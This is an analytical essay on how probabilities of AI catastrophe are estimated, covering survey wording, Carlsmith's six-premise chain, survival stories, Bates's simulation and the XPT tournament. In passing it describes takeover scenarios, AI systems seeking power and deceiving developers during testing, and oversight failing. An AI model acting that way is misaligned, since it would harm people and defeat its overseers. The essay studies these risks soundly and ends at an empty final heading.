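How far this matters depends on how strongly the equal shares pull people's answers. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a judged probability as a weighted sum of two parts, the support a person has for the event and a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely. In a simple version, if *b* is the share the person would give without any bias, *e* is the equal share and *w* is the strength of the pull, then

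answer = *w* × *e* + (1 − *w*) × *b*.

Suppose someone would assign 40% of the risk to loss of control if they had no bias. With a pull of 0.3 and four options, their answer is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 40% = 35.5%. Splitting loss of control into three options raises its total to 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 40% = 43%.

| Options shown | Equal share for loss of control | Answer if the pull is 0.1 | Answer if the pull is 0.3 |
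|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, war, misuse, other | 25% | 38.5% | 35.5% |
| Loss of control split into three | 50% | 41% | 43% |
| War split into three | 16.7% | 37.7% | 33% |

With the stronger pull, the choice of list alone moves the answer between 33% and 43%. This moderate effect could reverse the order of two sources of similar size, but it could not explain why one person gives takeover a quarter of the risk and another gives it three quarters. The respondents in 2020 were also not just spreading probability evenly, because their answers differed too much.

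The pull also affects "other", a single option that covers every unlisted way to ruin the future, however many there are. Fox and Clemen relate their finding to earlier research on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail. When researchers remove branches from such a diagram, people move too little of their probability to the branch for all other problems. The 20% median for "other" in 2020 may therefore have been too low.

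### Telling bias from real indifference

A respondent who gives each of the six options 16.7% might really believe they are equally likely. Researchers could test this by randomly giving half of a group the list of six options and the other half the list of four, which merges the three loss-of-control scenarios into one. Merging the scenarios doesn't change how likely they are, so someone who really thinks all six are equally likely should still give loss of control 50%, while someone who just spreads probability evenly over the listed options would give it 25%.

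Most people would probably fall somewhere in between, and researchers could use the model to measure where. The equal shares in the two groups differ by 25 percentage points, so the average answers should differ by 25 × *w* points. If the average answer for loss of control is 43% in the group with six options and 35.5% in the group with four, the difference is 7.5 points and *w* is 0.3. The researchers could then remove the pull toward equal shares from either average and recover the unbiased 40%.

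But the longer list might also teach people something. A respondent who had never considered that many AI systems could drift out of human control together would have good reason to raise their estimate after reading about it. Both groups should therefore read the same descriptions of all the scenarios first, so that only the number of boxes differs. A third group could be given a list with war split into three. If its answers for loss of control fall as the model predicts, reminders about loss of control cannot be the explanation.

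Such an experiment would need more people than the 75 who answered the 2020 survey. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, it would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference.

### Takeover, mass death and extinction

The most avoidable differences between answers come from questions about different outcomes. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research analysis of deaths in an AI takeover, arrives at its 25% chance of extinction by adding up three ways in which people could die:

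- AI systems expand their industry across the Earth and do not care enough to keep humans alive. Greenblatt gives this a 15% chance of causing extinction, and a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of people (which includes the 15%).
- The AI systems actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them, perhaps because training left them with odd preferences about humans. This adds about a 4% chance of extinction.
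- Killing people helps the AI systems to take power or keep it. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, this kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

Together these give a little under 25% for extinction, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average. That adds 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, so the expected share of people killed is about half.

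When asked about extinction, a respondent who accepts these figures will report four times their actual probability if they think of takeover instead, and about twice their actual probability if they think of their own chance of dying in a takeover.

Even "death" needs a definition. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes their minds so thoroughly, without their informed consent, that they become extremely different people, but as alive if they willingly have their minds copied into computers. Because he allows 300 years for an extinction, a takeover in 2090 that killed the last human in 2200 would count under his definition but not in a survey about extinction by 2100.

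Greenblatt does not think the gap between takeover and extinction should much change what people do, since any survivors would still be disempowered. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on alignment, but it doesn't help someone comparing surveys or anyone who cares mainly about people now alive.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known survey question on the subject combines two outcomes. For its third survey, published in January 2024, the research organisation AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half the respondents gave 5% or more, according to *Scientific American*'s *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Headlines reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But if a respondent's 5% was entirely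 for AI takeover, Greenblatt's figures would imply only a 1.25% chance of extinction.

AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. It asked others about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, although every such catastrophe would also count under the first question. One person could not consistently give both answers, but different researchers answered the two versions. AI Impacts assigned them at random, so a difference in who answered is an unlikely explanation. The result looks more like unpacking, since naming a way for the catastrophe to happen seems to have made it more believable. A third version, which limited the first question to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%.

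For a separate question, researchers assumed that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Equal shares would have been 20% each, but the median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%. Any tendency to give equal shares was therefore too weak to hide a widespread belief that this outcome is less likely than the others.

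AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its survey, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume such machines will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Others noted that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote concern about existential risk. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face objected that the survey left out the main conferences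 on AI ethics.

Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask them. She also said that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. AI Impacts had invited more people from a wider range of conferences to answer complaints about earlier surveys.

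Grace is right that asking about extinction is legitimate, and nobody can learn what researchers think of the risk without mentioning it. But inviting more people makes the median more precise without removing any effect of the wording. Dietterich's objection to the required assumption is sound for the questions that contain it, because their answers are conditional probabilities, not estimates of the overall risk. Van Erven's complaint is harder to satisfy, because specifying how extinction would happen makes a question clearer but, judging by the 10% median, could also make the answers more alarming. Dietterich also points out that few respondents analyze the risk carefully before answering, which applies to every version of the question.

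### Checks for a careful questioner

A questioner can start by asking separately for the probability of takeover, of the death of most people, and of extinction, each by the same date. If only deaths caused by a takeover count, each probability cannot be higher than the one before it. Anyone whose answers break this rule has misread a question or has not thought it through, and the questioner can ask them to try again.

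Showing people each answer as both a percentage and odds takes only a few seconds. A person who has written 2% can see that this means 1 in 50, and a person who has written 1 in 30 million can see that they have rated extinction by AI a hundred times less likely than their own death by lightning. If they then want to change their answer, the new one is probably closer to what they believe. Any examples should range from common to very rare, so that people don't choose the smallest number on the page just to mean "very unlikely".

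A questioner can check whether estimates are consistent by asking about each source separately and comparing the sum with the total. Asking some people for the probability of extinction and others for the probability of survival is a weaker check. Tversky and Koehler found that judgements of two complementary possibilities add up to 100%, and that the inconsistency appears with three or more. They also found that the sum exceeds the total by less when people judge frequencies, so a questioner could ask in how many of 1,000 futures each source would cause the catastrophe.

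The model behind *Interior Additivity* suggests that a questioner can reduce the pull of equal shares by subtracting one answer from another. Suppose someone's unbiased shares for war and misuse are 15% each, and the pull is again 0.3. A yes-or-no question has a starting point of 50%, so the person gives each source 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 15% = 25.5% when asked about it alone. They give "war or misuse" 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 30% = 36%. Subtracting the answer for war leaves 10.5% for misuse, because the 15 points from the starting point cancel out. If the questioner estimates every source this way, each figure is 70% of its unbiased value, and scaling the figures up to add to 100% restores the right shares. Real answers won't fit the model this neatly, but the method needs only a few extra questions.

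Asking for a range instead of a single number does not avoid the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people's lower and upper estimates also depended on the categories they saw. Researchers who cannot test several lists should at least publish the exact list they used, along with the share each source would get if the risk were divided equally.

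## Estimates built from a chain of steps, and their error bars

A forecaster can estimate the probability of a catastrophe by breaking the path to it into steps, estimating the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. This makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but the answer then depends on the number of steps and on how well the forecaster can imagine a world in which the earlier steps have happened.

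### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chain is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covers only existential catastrophes by 2070 in which misaligned AI systems seek power, so it leaves out misuse and human coups. The chain concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power over people.

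| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Halfway to certainty | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 74.3% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 70% | 52.0% |
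| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 82.5% | 42.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 70% | 30.0% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 97.5% | 29.3% |

The two premises at 40%, the third and fifth, lower the total the most. On the third, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many misaligned systems before deployment, unless the systems deceive their developers, who will be looking for deception. But developers can't directly control which goals a system learns in training, and competition could tempt the less careful ones to deploy a system they don't fully trust. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the loss of all human power. Governments might still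 recover control at that point, though he thinks the situation would already look dire.

The last two columns of the table show the effect of moving the probability of every premise halfway from Carlsmith's figure to 100%. None of the six changes is drastic by itself, but together they raise the total from 5% to 29%. Halving each of Carlsmith's original probabilities instead cuts the total to 0.08%. Moving only the third or only the fifth premise halfway to 100% gives a total of 9%, while moving only the sixth gives 5.3%, because it was already nearly certain.

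Carlsmith's own estimate swung similarly. His central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used high-end figures for every premise, the total reached about 40%. He also thought he should probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Small increases would have been enough. Raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

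### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

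Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, accepts that a low estimate in 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer error was the implied 25% chance for a candidate who had already won four unlikely stages, since he was evidently stronger than Silver had thought. Even people who know that they should condition each step on the earlier ones find it hard to adjust their estimates enough for events they are only imagining. They also overlook other routes to the same end. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. And since people favour middling probabilities, a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

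A made-up example shows how much conditioning can matter. Suppose a catastrophe needs three things to go wrong, and each depends mainly on how competent governments and companies are. If they are competent, each thing has a 10% chance of going wrong, and if they are incompetent, 90%. If both cases are equally likely, each thing has a 50% chance of going wrong when considered alone, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. The correct probability is the average of 0.1% (competent) and 72.9% (incompetent), which is 36.5%. Multiplication gives the same answer if the forecaster estimates each step assuming the earlier ones have gone wrong. The first failure makes incompetence much more likely, so the second step should get 82% and the third 89%, and 0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 is again 36.5%.

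Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will give each one a probability of about 50% and end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, suspected that this had happened in the report. Its result of 5% lies between those two figures, so it could come from the format as easily as from the evidence.

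Carlsmith anticipated the objection. In an appendix to his report, he restates the argument with three premises, assigns them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. The agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because he was used to thinking in six premises and tried to keep his probabilities consistent between the versions.

Soares's answers make a better test. On the three-premise version he put the probabilities at 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. On the six-premise version, choosing numbers off the cuff, he reached 69%, about eight percentage points lower, and he took the difference as a sign that the fallacy had affected him too. The number of steps can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%, since both estimates use the same three premises. Most of that gap comes from the 95% he gives to two premises that Carlsmith puts at 35% and 20%.

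Part of this disagreement is about warnings. Soares thinks that few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so humanity is unlikely to get a disaster it can survive and learn from. He also expects people to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith replied that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people and everyone knew it, he could easily imagine research bans and governments threatening to bomb each other's computing clusters. But he conceded that worlds with trillion-dollar damage and worlds where humanity loses all power might overlap more than he had allowed, and said he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise. Critics of long chains warn about this kind of error, in which the probability of one step isn't properly conditioned on the steps before it. Correcting it here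 could by itself nearly double his total.

Carlsmith's more general reply was that some claims are true only if many things happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. In his view, a good argument splits a claim into its natural parts and makes any common cause, such as general incompetence, a separate premise. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, or alignment might be easy and people might still get it wrong. He doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk, but if they made up half, his estimate would double from 5% to 10%.

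Soares also showed that a chain can make survival look unlikely. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. Giving these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% leaves only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith correctly answered that humanity might survive without meeting all three, but critics make the same objection to his own list.

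A more recent case is the blogger who put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. His chain has five steps:

- Someone builds AI that could seize power (90%).
- Ordinary training fails to align it (30%).
- More sophisticated methods fail too (30%).
- No near-disaster leads people to shut the systems down (40%).
- The AI is able to defeat humanity (80%).

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accuses the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated this objection, saying that he conditioned each step on the earlier ones. But he gives the sophisticated methods the same 70% chance of success as ordinary training, even though people would need them only if ordinary training had failed, in which case alignment is probably harder than average. The sophisticated methods might be good enough to offset this difficulty,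 but that needs an argument. Moving the probability of each of his five steps halfway to 100% would raise his 2.6% estimate to about 25%.

Harms objects in particular to using an "outside view" for each step, meaning a default figure that seems modest when one knows little about the details. The same habit can also produce alarming estimates. Someone who divides the next century into a hundred separate years and assumes a modest-seeming 99% chance of surviving AI in each will arrive at a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of a similar danger in long lists of alternative routes to catastrophe. Ten independent routes at a modest-seeming 10% each would give a total risk of 65%. Adding routes until the total feels high enough therefore doesn't fix an estimate built from too long a chain.

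### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with the ways in which humanity could survive. They think there are four main ones:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
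- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. They define destruction as extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, at any time in the next few thousand years. Their definition covers a far longer period than Carlsmith's and includes destruction by terrorists who use AI, so their totals should be higher than his.

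| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Each figure in the middle columns is the chance that a route saves humanity if the earlier routes have failed. The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist about every route, and the resulting chances of destruction differ by a factor of 6,561.

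Cappelen and colleagues think this approach puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. A sceptic who objects that stories of destruction are speculative must still believe some story of survival, and each of those has problems. A technical plateau would have to hold despite the money and talent now going into AI. A ban needs rivals to agree even though each wants the benefits. Alignment has to overcome conflicts over resources and over humanity's own plans to control AI. Oversight relies on fallible people and switches, and would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years while the systems grow more capable.

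"AI Survival Stories" concludes that the risk is at least 5%. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, extremely powerful AI has at least a 20% chance of arriving. The total risk is then below 5% only if alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working.

This is a useful check on anyone who thinks the risk is negligible, but Soares's objection to Carlsmith applies here too. Destruction still requires every survival story on the list to fail, so a person who gives each of the four about a 50% chance will end up near 1 in 16. Cappelen and colleagues mention that a fifth item could cover other survival stories. If it also had a 50% chance of success, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%, below the 5% they regard as a minimum. The survival stories may also fail for a common reason. Governments too divided to agree on a ban would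 probably be poor at oversight as well, and someone who forgets this will underestimate the risk.

The choice between listing steps to destruction and listing ways to survive therefore matters mainly because the two lists prompt different questions. Carlsmith's list makes people ask whether a disaster would grow so large, while the survival stories make them ask what exactly would stop it. If a forecaster gets very different totals from the two lists for the same outcome and period, at least one set of answers needs more thought.

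### What an error bar can mean

An estimate of 5% already expresses uncertainty about whether a catastrophe will happen, so it is not obvious what a range around it adds. Someone who writes "5%, but it could be anything from 1% to 25%" could mean at least three things.

Someone who gives a range for the risk may be unsure which model of AI is right. Suppose they are considering two. In one, training reliably produces systems that do what people want, and the risk of catastrophe is 1%. In the other, training often produces systems that only appear to do so, and the risk is 25%. If they think the two are equally likely, their overall probability of catastrophe is 13%. The ends of their range, 1% and 25%, are what their estimate would become if they learned which model was true.

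People who put an error bar on a probability may instead be predicting how their own view would change. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith says he dislikes statements such as "I'm 50% that my probability is above 80%", because it is unclear what sort of probability the second one is. He suggests asking what figure one would reach after thinking for some further length of time. On this reading, an error bar from 1% to 25% means that after, say, six months of study, the person would not be surprised to end up anywhere in that range. Carlsmith's central estimate swings with his mood, which is a reason to expect such changes, although his mood can change without his having learned anything.

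People making an estimate may also refuse to name a single number because they think the evidence does not support one. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hesitant pessimist who will say only that each of four survival stories has between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. Each story then has between a 75% and a 95% chance of failing, so the risk that all four fail is between 32% and 81% (the paper gives 24% for the lower end, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Even fairly narrow ranges for the steps can therefore produce a very wide range for the overall risk.

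These meanings lead to different decisions. Suppose a measure would eliminate the risk but sacrifice 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy. The person torn between the two models should adopt it, because 13% is more than 5%. Someone who says only that the risk is between 1% and 25% can't decide this way, because the measure is worthwhile at 25% but not at 1%. They need a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case they consider reasonable.

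Varying the steps of a chain also captures only part of the uncertainty. Carlsmith mentions two doubts about his chain as a whole, which no adjustment to a single premise can represent. The whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also discusses the subject most with people who are his friends and colleagues largely because they already worry about it.

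### Bates and the low-risk worlds

Alex Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that uncertainty about the steps should make people think the risk is much lower. Bates used a modified version of Carlsmith's chain to survey 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The modified chain assumed that someone builds the AI, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately set the AI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers to the six steps gives 18.7%.

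Bates then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to explain why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picks one person's answer to the first step at random, then one person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplies the six. Bates repeated this 5,000 times and treated each product as the level of risk in one world we might be living in. About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% of them had a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean was about 1.6%. (The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, that of three is the cube root, and so on.)

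Many worlds have a low risk because a high risk requires high answers at every step. One low answer makes the whole product low, and no single high answer can make up for it. Six answers of 60% give 4.7%. If one of them drops to 10%, the product falls to 0.8%, and raising another to 100% brings it back only to 1.3%.

The mechanism is sound. Low-risk worlds were still common, at about 35% to 40%, when Bates repeated the analysis with only the self-described experts, or with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in an Open Philanthropy contest on AI, though Open Philanthropy noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Using 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk is doubtful.

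### Which mean to use

The two models from the previous example, at 1% and 25%, have an arithmetic mean of 13% and a geometric mean of 5%. Suppose an insurer covers 200 houses for $100 each. Half have a 1% chance of flooding this year and half have a 25% chance, but nobody can tell which are which. The insurer should expect 1 flood in the first group and 25 in the second, which is 13% of all the houses. If it uses the geometric mean and charges $5 per house, it will collect $1,000 and pay out about $2,600. It would break even at $13 per house, as it would with any mix of houses whose risks average 13%.

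The geometric mean of probabilities isn't consistent. Suppose you have one of two bent coins, with equal chances of either. One lands heads 99% of the time and the other 1%, so the probability of heads is 50%. The geometric mean gives about 10% for heads and about 10% for tails, which don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of the odds avoids this by giving 50% for each. For the models at 1% and 25%, however, it gives 5.5%, and an insurer who used it would still lose money.

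Uncertainty about the steps does not by itself lower the probability that matters for a bet. When the draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of all the products equals the product of the average answers, which is 18.7% in this survey. Bates puts the arithmetic mean of the simulated worlds close to that, at perhaps around 15%. Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the choice of mean.

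A geometric mean is easier to defend when the numbers are several forecasters' opinions about one question. A single very high answer can dominate an arithmetic mean of small probabilities, and taking the geometric mean of the odds limits its influence. This defence has some force here because the survey consists of opinions. But the simulation treats those opinions as chances in different possible worlds, for which the arithmetic mean is right. If a respondent gives an AI only a 5% chance of overpowering humanity, that answer might reflect a real possibility that the world is safe or might just be a mistake, and the simulation cannot distinguish the two.

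Picking each answer separately also combines answers from people with different views. In the earlier example, suppose half the respondents think institutions are competent and answer 10% at all three steps, while the other half think they are incompetent and answer 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives an average of 36.5%, but mixing answers at random lowers it to 12.5%. Bates acknowledges that the method is brittle when steps are correlated. The effect in the survey may be modest, since respondents who estimated the total risk directly gave an average of 23.2%, against 18.7% from multiplying the steps. Bates also accepts that the model is limited to one dangerous AI. The risk will be higher if people contain the first one and then have to contain the next.

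Bates emphasizes the spread more than the 1.6%, and recommends spending much more on finding out whether the world is a high-risk or a low-risk one. This advice holds even with the arithmetic mean. Someone who gives equal weight to models at 1% and 25% faces an average risk of 13%, so they should adopt the earlier measure, which eliminates the risk but sacrifices 5% of what is at stake. If research could first establish which model is right, they would adopt the measure only in the 25% case and accept the 1% risk in the other, for an average loss of 3%. The research is therefore worth up to 2% of everything the catastrophe would destroy. If both models had put the risk at 13%, learning which one was right would be worth nothing for this decision.

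## How far people disagree, and whether the numbers should guide policy

Bates's respondents were all already interested in AI risk. The XPT, a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022, included people with a wider range of views. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the Forecasting Research Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the others in nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general.

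### The tournament and its results

Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their answers. Ordinary tournaments reward people whose forecasts come true, which doesn't work for a question about human extinction by 2100. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on such questions comes slowly and that good early indicators are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would answer and earned better scores for more accurate predictions.

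The XPT counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. It also asked about catastrophes, meaning events that kill more than 10% of all people within five years. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these median answers for AI:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
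| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about 8 times the superforecasters', and for 2030 it was about 200 times. People within each group disagreed too. The middle half of the AI experts' answers for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

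The superforecasters and AI experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do once people had built it, and less about whether it will exist. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI could replace all human labour, or had transformed the world just as profoundly. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

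Both medians depend on who took part. Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought that having 59 questions left too little discussion of each, as Alexander reports in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023).

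The people who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower risks. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, which measures this skill, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, partly because those groups had only 16 and 5 members. The superforecasters also predicted the experts' answers no better than the experts did. They scored better overall because they were good at predicting one another, which is easier for a small group of people who often discuss forecasts together.

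### What a percentage scale hides

Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest. A chart that runs from 0% to 100% can't show this, because nearly all the answers are crowded together at the bottom. On such a chart, estimates of one in a thousand and one in a million are about a tenth of a percentage point apart, the same distance as 40% and 40.1%. But with 8 billion people alive, the first implies 8 million expected deaths and the second implies 8,000.

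On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 10%, 1% and 0.1% are evenly spaced. If each factor of ten is one step, the two forecasters are three steps apart. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates spans a factor of 48, or about 1.7 steps.

A logarithmic scale can mislead in other ways. One in a billion and one in a trillion are also three steps apart, but the expected deaths are 8 and 0.008, and the difference would affect hardly any policy. At the top of the scale, 50% and 99% are only a third of a step apart, although humanity is fifty times as likely to survive if the risk is 50%. Plotting the logarithm of the odds (1 to 1 for 50%, 99 to 1 for 99%) spreads out the probabilities at both ends of the scale.

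The factor of 100 billion therefore mostly shows that forecasters have no common way of estimating very small probabilities, which fits with how far the public's answers fell when the institute asked for odds. The factor of 8 between the two medians matters more to someone deciding what to do, because a costly measure can be worthwhile if the risk is 3% but not if it is 0.38%.

### The case against using the numbers

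The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not use any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept forecasting as an academic exercise and as an aid to private decisions. But they argue that a democratic state has to justify its limits on people's freedom, and should not base them on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from publishing their AI models for anyone to download, it imposes a real loss on the people who would have used them, and an expert's estimate of 10% does not justify that loss unless the expert can explain the number.

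Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic. One is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, and the estimate for a driver might vary by 20% depending on the data, which an insurer can tolerate. A reference class is harder to find for political events. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, points out that a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations or at countries that had left other international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone will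 build superintelligence or lose control of it.

*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) is one of the more thorough attempts to estimate the risk from reference classes. Its estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. Freitas Groff concludes that there is a case for concern that doesn't rest on speculation, and that most of the classes don't support a probability of extinction above 50%. Both conclusions are fair if the classes are relevant at all. But the highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, and the medians of the XPT's two groups both lie within that range, so the estimates can't settle the dispute between the groups.

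The XPT offers some support for the argument about past cases. Alexander noticed that experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there was clear past data, such as on global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Their answers diverged on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI.

A forecaster could also deduce the probability from a reliable theory, as is possible for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests then show roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this relies on much shakier assumptions and doesn't show whether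 people would lose control of the AI.

That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects isn't enough to support it, because the skill doesn't carry over. In their example, someone who has called many elections correctly announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, and nobody should believe it. Track records also don't favour either side in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

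Waiting to see whether humanity survives would not do much to settle the disagreement either. Suppose you think the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right probability of extinction by 2100. Survival has a probability of 97% if the experts are right and 99.62% if the superforecasters are, so if humanity survives, your confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise from 50% to only 50.7%.

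### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

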